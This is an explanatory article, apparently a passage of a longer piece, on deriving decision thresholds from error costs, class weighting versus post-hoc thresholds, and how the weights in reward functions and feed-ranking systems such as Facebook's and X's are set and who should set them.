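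Suppose that, among people with the same risk score, police re-arrest 36% of group A and 30% of group B within two years. If police arrest only people who have reoffended, and catch a share c of a group's reoffenders, that group's true rate of reoffending is its re-arrest rate divided by c. Group A therefore reoffends more often unless police catch its reoffenders at least 1.2 times as often as group B's (36 ÷ 30). The developer cannot calculate this ratio from the re-arrest rates. If victim surveys or studies of policing suggest that it is between 1.1 and 1.5, the developer cannot safely say which group reoffends more.

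Researchers can also add a known error to clean data and test whether a method handles it, as Isley and colleagues did with admissions scores. The result applies to a real system only if that system's error resembles the added one.

### Measuring the real outcome

The most direct check is to measure what the label is meant to capture in a random sample that includes people with low scores. For example, a bank can approve a small random share of the loan applicants it would normally reject, though it will lose money on some of these loans. Because the bank chose these applicants at random, it can justifiably count each of their outcomes several times to represent the similar applicants it still rejected.

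Checking a system in other hospitals or schools can reveal a serious failure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

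A trial tests whether using the system improves people's lives. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used data to identify students who needed help raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. A study without random assignment suggests that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect. Where a trial isn't possible, researchers can sometimes compare people just above and just below the score at which help begins. This is cheaper, but it measures the effect only for people near the cutoff.

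None of these studies of graduation or dropout tests the label alone, because extra advice might help students however a university chooses them. A system with a good label can also fail because staff ignore it. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

To isolate the label's effect, a trial would have to offer the same help in every group and change only how people are chosen. A health system could randomly assign half its clinics to pick patients by predicted cost and the other half to pick them by predicted illness, then examine patients in both groups a year later. It should also examine the patients the clinics did not pick, because they bear much of the harm from a bad label.

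## From error costs to a decision rule

A model trained on sound labels can estimate the probability that a patient is ill or that a borrower will default, but the system still has to turn this probability into an action. If the people responsible can say how bad each kind of error is, they can calculate the best probability threshold for acting.

### Deriving the threshold

A yes-or-no decision has four possible costs. C(FP) is the cost of a false positive and C(FN) the cost of a false negative. C(TP) and C(TN) are the costs of the two correct decisions, which may be zero, or negative if the decision brings a gain. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) puts the predictions in the rows of the cost matrix and the actual classes in the columns, in this way:

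| | Actually positive | Actually negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | C(TP) | C(FP) |
| **Do not act** | C(FN) | C(TN) |

The scikit-learn guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses the reverse convention. Copying a matrix unchanged from one convention to the other swaps the costs of the two errors, so referring to the costs by name is safer than referring to them by row and column.

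Suppose correct decisions cost nothing, and let p be the probability that the case is positive. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(FP). Not acting has an expected cost of p × C(FN). Acting is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × C(FP) ≤ p × C(FN), which rearranges to

p ≥ C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1/5, or 20%. The corresponding odds are 1 to 4, which are easy to confuse with the probability. A code comment in scikit-learn's guide gives a recommended threshold of 1/5 for costs of 1 and 5, where the formula gives 1/6. Using the odds as the threshold makes little difference when the costs are very unequal, but with equal costs it would give a threshold of 100% instead of 50%.

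Correct decisions often have costs too. The general rule compares p × C(TP) + (1 − p) × C(FP) with p × C(FN) + (1 − p) × C(TN), and says to act when

p ≥ (C(FP) − C(TN)) / [(C(FP) − C(TN)) + (C(FN) − C(TP))].

Each difference is the extra cost of getting that kind of case wrong. Suppose a scan costs 1, a missed illness costs 20, and a detected illness costs 5 for the scan and treatment together. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 15), or 6.25%. Leaving out the treatment cost would lower it to 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%.

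### What makes a cost matrix sensible

Elkan calls a cost matrix reasonable if an error always costs more than the right decision for the same case, which means that C(FP) > C(TN) and C(FN) > C(TP). If only the second condition holds, acting is the best choice in every case and no model is needed.

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every cost, changes no decision. The costs affect decisions only through the threshold, so two people who disagree about all four costs can still agree about whom to flag.

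Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. The example is a well-known set of German loan applications, published with this matrix:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse the loan** | 0 | 1 |
| **Approve the loan** | 5 | 0 |

A bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries in the top row should be equal. The 1 is profit the bank missed compared with making a good loan, while the 5 is money it lost compared with making no loan.

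To show the inconsistency, Elkan imagines a bank with four customers, one in each cell of the cost matrix. The bank loses 5 on the default and gains 1 on the repaid loan, so it is 4 worse off overall. A bank with four repaid loans is 4 better off, so the two banks' results differ by 8. The matrix gives them total costs of 6 and 0, which differ by only 6.

A consistent matrix has zeros for both refusals, 5 for the default and −1 for the repaid loan. Both this matrix and the faulty one give a threshold of 1 / (1 + 5), or 1/6, for refusing a loan. The mistake added 1 to both entries in the "would repay" column, so the choice for each applicant stays the same. The mistake would still mislead a bank that used the totals to decide whether lending was worthwhile at all.

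Other baseline mistakes do change decisions. If the bank counts the same profit twice, as a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and a gain of 1 for approving one, the threshold becomes 2 / (2 + 5), or 29%, and the bank approves many loans that lose money on average. Elkan recommends measuring gains and losses from the bank's position before the decision, so that every cell has the same baseline.

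### A thousand patients

Suppose a calibrated model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups: 800 with a 1% risk of a disease, 150 with a 10% risk and 50 with a 60% risk. On average, 8, 15 and 30 patients in these groups are ill, or 53 in total. A false positive has a cost of 1, and a correct decision has a cost of 0. The last four columns show the total cost of each policy for different false-negative costs, with the lowest in bold.

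| Policy | False positives | False negatives | C(FN) = 1 | C(FN) = 20 | C(FN) = 99 | C(FN) = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 53 | 53 | 1,060 | 5,247 | 10,600 |
| Flag the 60% group | 20 | 23 | **43** | 480 | 2,297 | 4,620 |
| Flag the 60% and 10% groups | 155 | 8 | 163 | **315** | **947** | 1,755 |
| Flag everyone | 947 | 0 | 947 | 947 | **947** | **947** |
| *Threshold from the formula* | | | *50%* | *4.8%* | *1%* | *0.5%* |

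The formula gives the policy with the lowest cost each time. At a cost of 99, the last two policies tie because the threshold is exactly 1%, which is also the risk of the largest group. Flagging that group as well adds 792 false alarms and finds 8 more ill patients, or 99 false alarms per additional patient found.

Flagging the top two groups is the best policy if a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that cannot decide whether the ratio is 20 or 50 does not need to settle the question for these patients. The exact ratio would matter more if the risks were spread evenly instead of falling into three groups.

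The formula assumes that flagging one patient does not affect the cost of flagging another. If a clinic can see only 100 people, it can't flag the top two groups, and its capacity sets the cutoff instead.

The rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. The chest X-ray scores in Rudolph and colleagues' study were far too low, so a hospital that applied a 4.8% threshold to them would miss many effusions.

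A team can recalibrate the scores first, or it can try many thresholds on cases that the model was not trained on and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Scikit-learn's guide takes the second approach with the German loan data. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model's errors on 250 test applicants cost 232. Tuning lowered the threshold to 0.02 and the cost to 134. Refusing all 250 applicants would have cost 175, so the bank would have done better without the model than with it at the default threshold. The tuned threshold is far below 1/6, probably because the scores were poorly calibrated, though chance may also have contributed in such a small dataset. When the guide repeated the tuning on the data used to train the model, the resulting threshold was 0.28, because the model fitted those cases so closely that a wide range of thresholds produced almost no errors.

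### Costs that vary and a third option

Sometimes the cost of an error depends on the case. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, since it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. In the general formula, these figures give a threshold of (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x):

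| Payment | Refuse if the probability of fraud is at least |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |

No single threshold would suit all three payments. The thresholds also depend on the two figures for refusals, which are rough guesses. Scikit-learn's version of the example uses a gain of €50 and a loss of €5, which lowers the threshold for a €100 payment from 15% to 4.5%.

A system with three or more possible actions should choose the one with the lowest expected cost. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) adds the option of deferring a German loan application, at a cost of 0.5 whether or not the applicant would default. If p is the probability of default, approving has an expected cost of 5p, refusing 1 − p and deferring 0.5. The bank should therefore approve below 10%, refuse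 above 50% and defer in between. If deferring cost 1, refusing would never cost more than deferring, so the bank would have no reason to defer. Elkan calls such an option "dominated".

### Forecasting an amount

Many models predict an amount, such as tomorrow's demand for a product, and forecasting too little may cost more than forecasting too much. The classic example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose how many newspapers to stock before knowing how many customers will come. Let b be the cost of each unit short and h the cost of each unit left over. Another unit is worth stocking if the chance that somebody will need it is at least

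h / (b + h).

This is the same threshold as before, with a leftover unit as the false positive and a shortage as the false negative. The seller should keep adding units until the probability that the stock covers demand reaches b / (b + h). That stock level is the b / (b + h) quantile of demand. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the amount that demand stays at or below 90% of the time. *Efficient Empirical Bayes prediction under check loss using Asymptotic Risk Estimates* (2015) gives the same solution and notes that a lost sale usually costs much more than holding stock.

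Suppose a hospital pharmacy prepares doses of a drug and must throw away any left at the end of the day. A wasted dose costs 1. A missing dose costs 8, because staff have to make it in a hurry. On ten typical days, the wards need 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22, 28 and 45 doses.

| Forecast | Doses prepared each day | Wasted in ten days | Short in ten days | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 17 | 18 | 48 | 402 |
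| Mean | 20 | 35 | 35 | 315 |
| 8/9 quantile | 28 | 97 | 17 | 233 |

The quantile forecast is too high on eight of the ten days but still has the lowest cost. The mean is instead the best forecast if the cost grows with the square of the error, as *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) sets out. The median is best if the cost is proportional to the size of the error and equal in both directions.

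A developer can train a model to forecast the quantile directly by minimizing the quantile loss. If q is the chosen quantile, f the forecast and y the actual amount, this loss is q × (y − f) when the forecast is too low and (1 − q) × (f − y) when it is too high. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) uses it for stock planning. Electricity companies face the same problem when they bid in power markets or hold reserves for wind and solar power, according to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015).

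A model trained for one quantile is useful for only one ratio of costs. If the cost of a missing dose fell to 3, the pharmacy would need the 3/4 quantile, which is 22 doses. With a forecast of the whole distribution of demand, it could look up the new quantile without training another model.

### Class weights and resampling

Developers of yes-or-no models can likewise train the model to estimate probabilities and use the costs afterwards to set the threshold, or they can build the costs into training.

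Class weighting multiplies the loss on one class by a number w. With the logarithmic loss and a weight on ill patients, the loss is −w ln p for an ill patient and −ln(1 − p) for a healthy one. If a patient's true risk is q, the output that minimises the expected loss is no longer q but

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w = 20, the best outputs for the three groups of patients are 0.17, 0.69 and 0.97 instead of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.60. A cutoff of 0.5 then flags the top two groups, as does a threshold of 4.8% on the true risks. In theory, the two approaches lead to the same decisions.

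The weighted outputs are not probabilities, and treating them as such counts the costs twice. If a developer trained with a weight of 20 and also lowered the threshold to 4.8%, the model would flag all 1,000 patients, at a cost of 947 instead of 315.

Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. Elkan proved that a method that normally uses a threshold of 0.5 will make decisions at a threshold of t if the developer multiplies the number of negative examples by t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 1/21, the factor is 1/20, so the developer would keep about 47 of the 947 healthy patients. This undersampling throws away data. Oversampling instead duplicates cases from the rarer class. A popular variant, SMOTE, creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones, which in medicine can produce combinations of values that no patient could have.

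When one class is rare, many developers resample the data to get equal numbers of both classes, without thinking about costs. This also sets a cost weight. With 53 ill and 947 healthy patients, balancing the classes and using a cutoff of 0.5 treats a miss as about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. If the disease became rarer, the implied weight would rise, even though missing a case would be no worse for the patient.

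In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients to compare models trained on the original data with models trained on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. None of the three methods systematically improved the AUC, which typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the predicted probabilities became much less accurate. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in the data had, undersampling left the AUC of one type of model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.04.

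The one exception on AUC was a dataset of 3.7 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care, where undersampling raised AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. The researchers tested only one-to-one balancing, and milder ratios might do less damage.

Recalibration can repair much of the harm. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of models built from many decision trees, a single recalibration step restored calibration to roughly its original level. But Carriero and colleagues found in simulations, summarised in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), that recalibration does not always work. The review points out that moving the threshold has the same effect on decisions as resampling and leaves the probabilities intact. In 2001, Elkan similarly advised training on the data as they are and then calculating the best decision from the probabilities.

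### Testing weights of 99 to 1

Class weighting keeps all the data, so it avoids some of the problems of resampling. Training a model on the costs people care about also seems natural. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained neural networks to classify chest X-rays and the everyday photographs in the standard CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. In each experiment, one class counted 99 times as much as any other.

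The researchers trained one set of networks on the weighted loss and another on the ordinary loss, then applied the weights to the second set's outputs after training, using the formula above. They trained each kind five times and judged both on the weighted loss, where lower is better. They also calculated a "classification utility", the total weight of the images that the network classified correctly, where higher is better. The table gives averages over the five runs.

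| Class with the extra weight | Loss, weighted in training | Loss, weighted afterwards | Utility, weighted in training | Utility, weighted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
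| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every row, the networks trained on the weighted loss did worse on that loss than those weighted afterwards. For every class except infiltration, the worst of the five runs that applied the weights after training beat the best run that applied them during training. The effect on decisions was smaller, as expected, since a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

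The economists Autor and colleagues attribute the result to a weaker incentive to learn. Suppose half of all films show a disease, and a network can't yet tell apart two equally common kinds of film, one with an 80% chance of the disease and one with a 20% chance, so it outputs 50% for every film. Learning the difference lowers the average logarithmic loss from 0.69 to 0.50. With weights of 99 to 1, scaled to average 1, the loss falls only from 0.056 to 0.048, because the best outputs for the two kinds are close, at 0.997 and 0.961. Training adjusts the network in proportion to how much the loss improves, so this difference has little effect on it.

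This explanation is incomplete. At a threshold of 1%, the system would flag both kinds of film anyway, so a weighted loss should give the difference little importance. Autor and colleagues also note that weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities, and only 0.3% of their training films had the pneumonia label. Learning easy distinctions may help a network make the difficult ones near the threshold, but the experiments did not test this. They provide better evidence that weighting in training can backfire than they do for why it backfires.

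The experiments also covered only two kinds of image data and mostly one very lopsided ratio. The researchers used the test data to pick the best point in each training run. This inflated all the scores somewhat but gave both methods the same advantage. Ignoring the costs altogether was worse than either method. Networks trained with weights clearly beat those trained without them when the outputs were left unadjusted.

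### When weighting in training helps

Applying the costs after training works well if the model's probabilities are right, but a simple model may be unable to get them right however much data it has. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra proved in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2010) that if the family of models includes the true probabilities, ordinary training followed by the right threshold becomes optimal as the data grow, whatever the costs. They also showed that this can fail when the family does not include the true probabilities.

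A linear model with two inputs shows why. It divides the cases with a straight line, and changing the threshold shifts the line without rotating it. In the researchers' example, the positive and negative cases form two overlapping clouds of different shapes. The best line when misses are very costly is perpendicular to the best line when false alarms are very costly. Changing the threshold can't turn one line into the other, but training the model with the costs can find either.

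They tried this on 1,000 past applicants to a German bank, using the estimated profit or loss on each loan as the cost. The linear model with an adjusted threshold earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant, and the one trained with weights earned 19.8. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, although a paired test favoured weighting (p < 0.01). On two datasets with only a few hundred cases each, weighting made little difference. Weighting can cause overfitting when costly cases are rare, because a few examples then dominate the training loss.

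Finocchiaro and colleagues found a clearer advantage with linear models trained on samples of 500 from the German loan data. They repeated the experiment 100 times with the published costs of 5 and 1:

| Training | Average cost per applicant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, ordinary cutoff | 0.796 | 69% |
| Unweighted, best threshold found by search | 0.685 | 60% |
| Weighted | 0.627 | 50% |

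The model with the lowest accuracy had the lowest cost. Refusing every applicant would cost about 0.70, because 70% of the people in the data were good risks. Even with the best threshold, the unweighted model was barely better than refusing everyone. When the researchers replaced the linear model with a larger neural network, the gap between the methods narrowed, as the theory predicts. On two tasks with three classes, weighting gave no clear benefit.

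The same pattern holds for forecasts of amounts. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) compared two methods. The first fits a distribution to the data and then chooses the best decision, while the second fits the distribution to minimise the cost of the resulting decisions. They proved that the first can do better when the assumed distribution is nearly right, but the second does better when it is wrong enough. For example, a pharmacy that assumed its demand followed a bell curve would badly underestimate the chance of needing 45 doses in a day.

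Model size does not explain every result. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, trained deep networks on losses that average over a range of possible costs. These networks had lower costs and higher accuracy than networks trained on the ordinary logarithmic loss. Unlike a fixed weight of 99 to 1, the averaged losses spread the emphasis over many thresholds, and that may be why they did not make the results worse. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize*, compared the approaches on nine real datasets with costs that varied from case to case. Using the costs in the decision rule generally mattered more than using them in training, and doing both was generally no better than using them in the decision rule alone.

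### What a developer should compare

These results make unweighted training with a cost-based threshold a sensible default, particularly for a flexible model with plenty of data. Weighted training is worth testing if the model is simple or its probabilities remain poor after recalibration. The comparison should include:

1. An unweighted model, recalibrated if necessary, with the threshold from the formula.
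2. The same model with the cheapest threshold found on separate validation data.
3. A weighted model with a cutoff of 0.5, and again with a threshold found on the validation data.
4. Flagging everyone and flagging nobody.

The developer should calculate the total cost of each option on the same test cases, which must not have been used for training or for choosing a threshold. The test cases should also have the same share of positives as the population where the system will run. A balanced test set, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, would make false alarms look far too rare. In the example of the 1,000 patients, flagging everyone produces about 18 false alarms for each ill patient found, but it would produce only one in a balanced test set.

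Comparing training losses would not settle the question, because the weighted and unweighted models minimise different quantities. Comparing accuracy would not settle it either, as the German loan data show. Each kind of model should be trained several times, since two runs of the same method can differ more than the methods do. The calculation is also worth repeating for a few plausible cost ratios.

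If the weighted and unweighted models have about equal error costs, the unweighted model is the better choice because it is easier to adapt. If a hospital decides that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20, it only has to lower the threshold from 4.8% to 2.0%, and a second hospital can use the same model with a different threshold. A model trained with the old weight would need retraining, or at least a conversion of its outputs back into probabilities.

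## Setting the weights and deciding who sets them

The calculations so far assumed that a missed illness counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, and a bad loan five times as much as a lost customer. A hospital or a bank needs a way to set these cost ratios, and each of the usual methods reflects a different group's view.

| Method | What it captures | Whose view it records | How it tends to fail |
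|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting data | Money gained or lost | The organisation's | Leaves out harm that other people bear |
| Money values for harms | What people pay to reduce a risk | The public's, as buyers | Gives more weight to people with more money |
| Asking practitioners when they would act | Professional judgement about a typical case | The profession's | Depends on the wording, and on worries such as workload or lawsuits |
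| Past choices or pairwise comparisons | The trade-offs that the choices imply | Whoever made the choices | Mixes values with mistakes and habits |
| Public deliberation | Opinions formed after hearing evidence | The people in the room | Slow, small, and sensitive to who briefs the group |

**Accounting data** are the easiest to use. Suppose a bank loses $10,000 on a default and earns $2,000 on a repaid loan. By the threshold formula, it should refuse applicants whose chance of default is at least 2 / (2 + 10), or 17%. But a refused applicant who would have repaid may have to borrow elsewhere at an extra cost of $3,000, which the bank's books don't record. Including that cost raises the threshold to 5 / (5 + 10), or 33%.

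**Money values** can be put on harms that never appear in accounts. If people will pay $500 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 20,000, they in effect value preventing one death at $10 million. Missing a disease that kills one in 100 untreated patients then costs $100,000. If an unnecessary scan costs $1,000, the ratio is 100 to 1 and the threshold for ordering a scan is about 1%. In a poorer town where people would pay only $100 for the same reduction in risk, the ratio falls to 20 to 1 and the threshold rises to 4.8%, although the disease is just as deadly there. Using one value for everyone avoids this difference, but somebody has to choose that value.

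Practitioners often find it easier to name the risk at which they would act than to say how much worse one error is than another. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below, is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (90 ÷ 10). The team should also ask how many unnecessary biopsies the doctor would accept to find one more cancer. If the answer is 30, the threshold should be 1/31, or 3.2%. The team should show the doctor both answers and ask which one to keep.

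Inferring the weights from **past choices** avoids the problem of wording, but those choices also depend on how people estimated the risk. Suppose doctors order a scan whenever a patient's true risk is above 5%. They may think a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, or they may overestimate a 5% risk as 20% and think a miss is only four times as bad. The records fit both explanations, so a model that used the 19-to-1 ratio might repeat a mistake about risk.

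**Pairwise comparisons** reduce this problem by telling people the outcomes. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, flagging the top two risk groups was the best policy if a miss was between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who sees how many false alarms and misses each policy produces, and prefers that one, is therefore implying a ratio between those two figures. More comparisons narrow the range. Because people answer inconsistently, analysts usually fit a model such as

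P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−k(cost of B − cost of A)</sup>),

where k measures how reliably people choose the option with the lower cost. The analyst then looks for the weights that make the actual answers most likely.

**Public deliberation** produces a range of answers that someone has to combine. Suppose five members of a citizens' panel think a miss is 2, 5, 10, 20 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The average ratio is 27, which gives a threshold of 3.5%. Converting each ratio to a threshold and then averaging gives 13%. The median gives 9.1% in either order, but it ignores how strongly the member who said 100 feels.

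### Checking weights by the trades they imply

A team can check its weights, however it set them, by working out the trade-offs they imply. It divides one weight by another, states the result in a plain sentence, and asks the people responsible whether they would defend it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for research on self-driving cars.

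The cars in that research learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function sets the points for progress, collisions and so on, so its numbers are cost weights. The researchers compared three drives: staying parked, arriving safely, and crashing halfway. They then found the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

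G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a drive. A simple invented case shows what this reveals. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre, loses C points in a crash, and earns nothing when parked. On a trip of D kilometres, a safe arrival earns D and a crash halfway earns D/2 − C. The two sides are equal when there are (C − D/2)/D safe trips for each crash. Adding the half-trip that ends in the crash, the car covers exactly C kilometres per crash. A penalty of 20 points therefore makes driving worthwhile even with a crash every 20 km. To rule out driving that is worse than one crash per million kilometres, the penalty must be a million points.

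If the penalty is less than half the trip's reward, the result is worse, because the drive that ends in a crash scores higher than the parked car. With a penalty of three points on a 10 km trip, that drive earns two points and the parked car earns none.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely, nine of which allowed the calculation. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total to the drive that ended in a crash than to staying parked. Even the most cautious of the nine would have given driving a higher total than staying parked for a car with about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

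That estimate is rough because the team multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes among drivers of that age by 37 to allow for alcohol. Even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it. The calculation also ignored discounting, a common training technique that makes later rewards count for less. The papers are research from before mid-2021, so the results don't describe the software in cars on the road today.

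A crash penalty chosen to suit a car that is still learning will be too low for one that drives well. Knox and colleagues accept that a high penalty can teach a beginner never to move, which a researcher might give as a reason for a low one. They propose starting with a car that already drives competently, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the car improves.

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their weights had adjusted them by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked satisfactory. Weights that produce good behaviour in the test scenarios may not be sensible elsewhere. A team can check the weights before training the car.

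### Facebook's points for likes and comments

Companies rarely disclose how they chose their weights, but leaked documents show how Facebook did it. In late 2017, people were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. Facebook decided to rank its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions" and gave its staff little over a month to work out what each interaction was worth. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists the points at launch in early 2018:

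| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The company multiplied the total by a factor for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's long comment was therefore worth nine points.

Staff had combined several of the methods above. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would then write. These experiments measure what keeps people posting, which is more obviously in the company's interest than in the user's. The survey seems not to have covered the content of posts or comments, according to a researcher whom Metz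 quotes, so a five-word insult could score as highly as a kind reply.

Interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed all rose during 2018. But that autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive content was spreading furthest. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that one example was a post about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. That many long comments, at 30 points each before the closeness factor, would count for as much as 480,000 likes. The social media team of a party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is one team's impression, but Facebook's own analysis of BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers also found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks.

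The weight on emoji reactions had a similar problem. According to Digital Trends, Facebook counted them above likes because it considered a reaction a stronger sign that someone wants to see similar posts. That is plausible for "love" but much less so for "angry". Nieman Lab (2021) describes an employee asking whether the fivefold weight would favour controversial posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

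Facebook first cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, planned to cut it to zero. Its data scientists found that once the weight was zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were just as active as before. Facebook publicly describes its revisions as refinements based on research and user feedback, but according to an internal document from July 2020, staff had also consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

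### X's published weights

X publishes its weights. On 13 August 2026, it released the numbers behind its "For You" feed, and it has changed some of them since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, has followed the changes up to early December:

| Action by the viewer | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
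| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

After the release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. Antipov (2026) explains in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X corrected this the next day. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, so the formula doesn't count likes or reports that have already happened. X added that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

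The correction is right about counts, but rarity is a poor reason for a large weight, because the probability already reflects it. At the August weights, raising a viewer's chance of reporting a post by one in 1,000 lowered the score by 0.234, as much as lowering the chance of a like by 47 percentage points. X may well think a report is that bad, but it should give that as its reason for the weight.

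The table also shows why weights only make sense as ratios. X increased the "not interested" penalty on four occasions, by 29% in total. The penalty rose from 8.6 to 11.1 times the weight on sending a post by direct message. It fell from 86 to 79 times the weight on a like, because X had raised that weight by a larger percentage.

Nobody outside X can confirm that the live system uses the published numbers, and Mick notes that at least one relevant switch is missing from the public code. The weights are also only part of the formula. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, describes later steps that multiply the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and give replies between mutual followers a weight of 20 instead of 5. X also released weights in 2023, but Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that it had not kept them up to date, so anyone quoting a weight should give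 its date.

### Who should decide

Developers usually set the weights, and the best argument for this is that they understand how the weights affect the results. At Facebook, for example, a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so halving the score of a bad post could still leave it at the top of the feed. An outsider would be unlikely to foresee this. Developers can also test a change on some users first and reverse it quickly.

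The main objection to letting companies set the weights is their incentives. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that private and social incentives to close the gap between a model's objective and society's can differ greatly, so the important question is whose version of accuracy governs the system. At Facebook, an employee foresaw the problem with reactions, but the company took years to act.

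In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) argue that users should decide, and ask why companies should determine how people experience their apps. They introduce MySky, a tool that lets people on the social network Bluesky see how their feed works and change it. The argument is strong for feeds because people want different things from them, and most of the effects fall on the reader.

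Evidence also suggests that companies misjudge what users want. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared 715 X users' answers to a survey of values with the posts in their feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into the "For You" feed when they conflicted with a person's values than when they matched them. People may describe themselves as more high-minded than they are, so their stated values aren't a perfect guide either. The researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by those values, but they warn that it could just echo a person's tastes.

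User control works less well when the system's errors harm other people. A passenger in a hurry might choose a lower crash penalty than a cyclist would. The argument for giving the people affected a say is that they suffer the errors without having chosen the system, and they know about losses that nobody else records, like the refused borrower's $3,000. But they disagree with each other. A patient whose cancer went undetected and a healthy person who had a needless biopsy will probably want different weights, and somebody still has to combine them.

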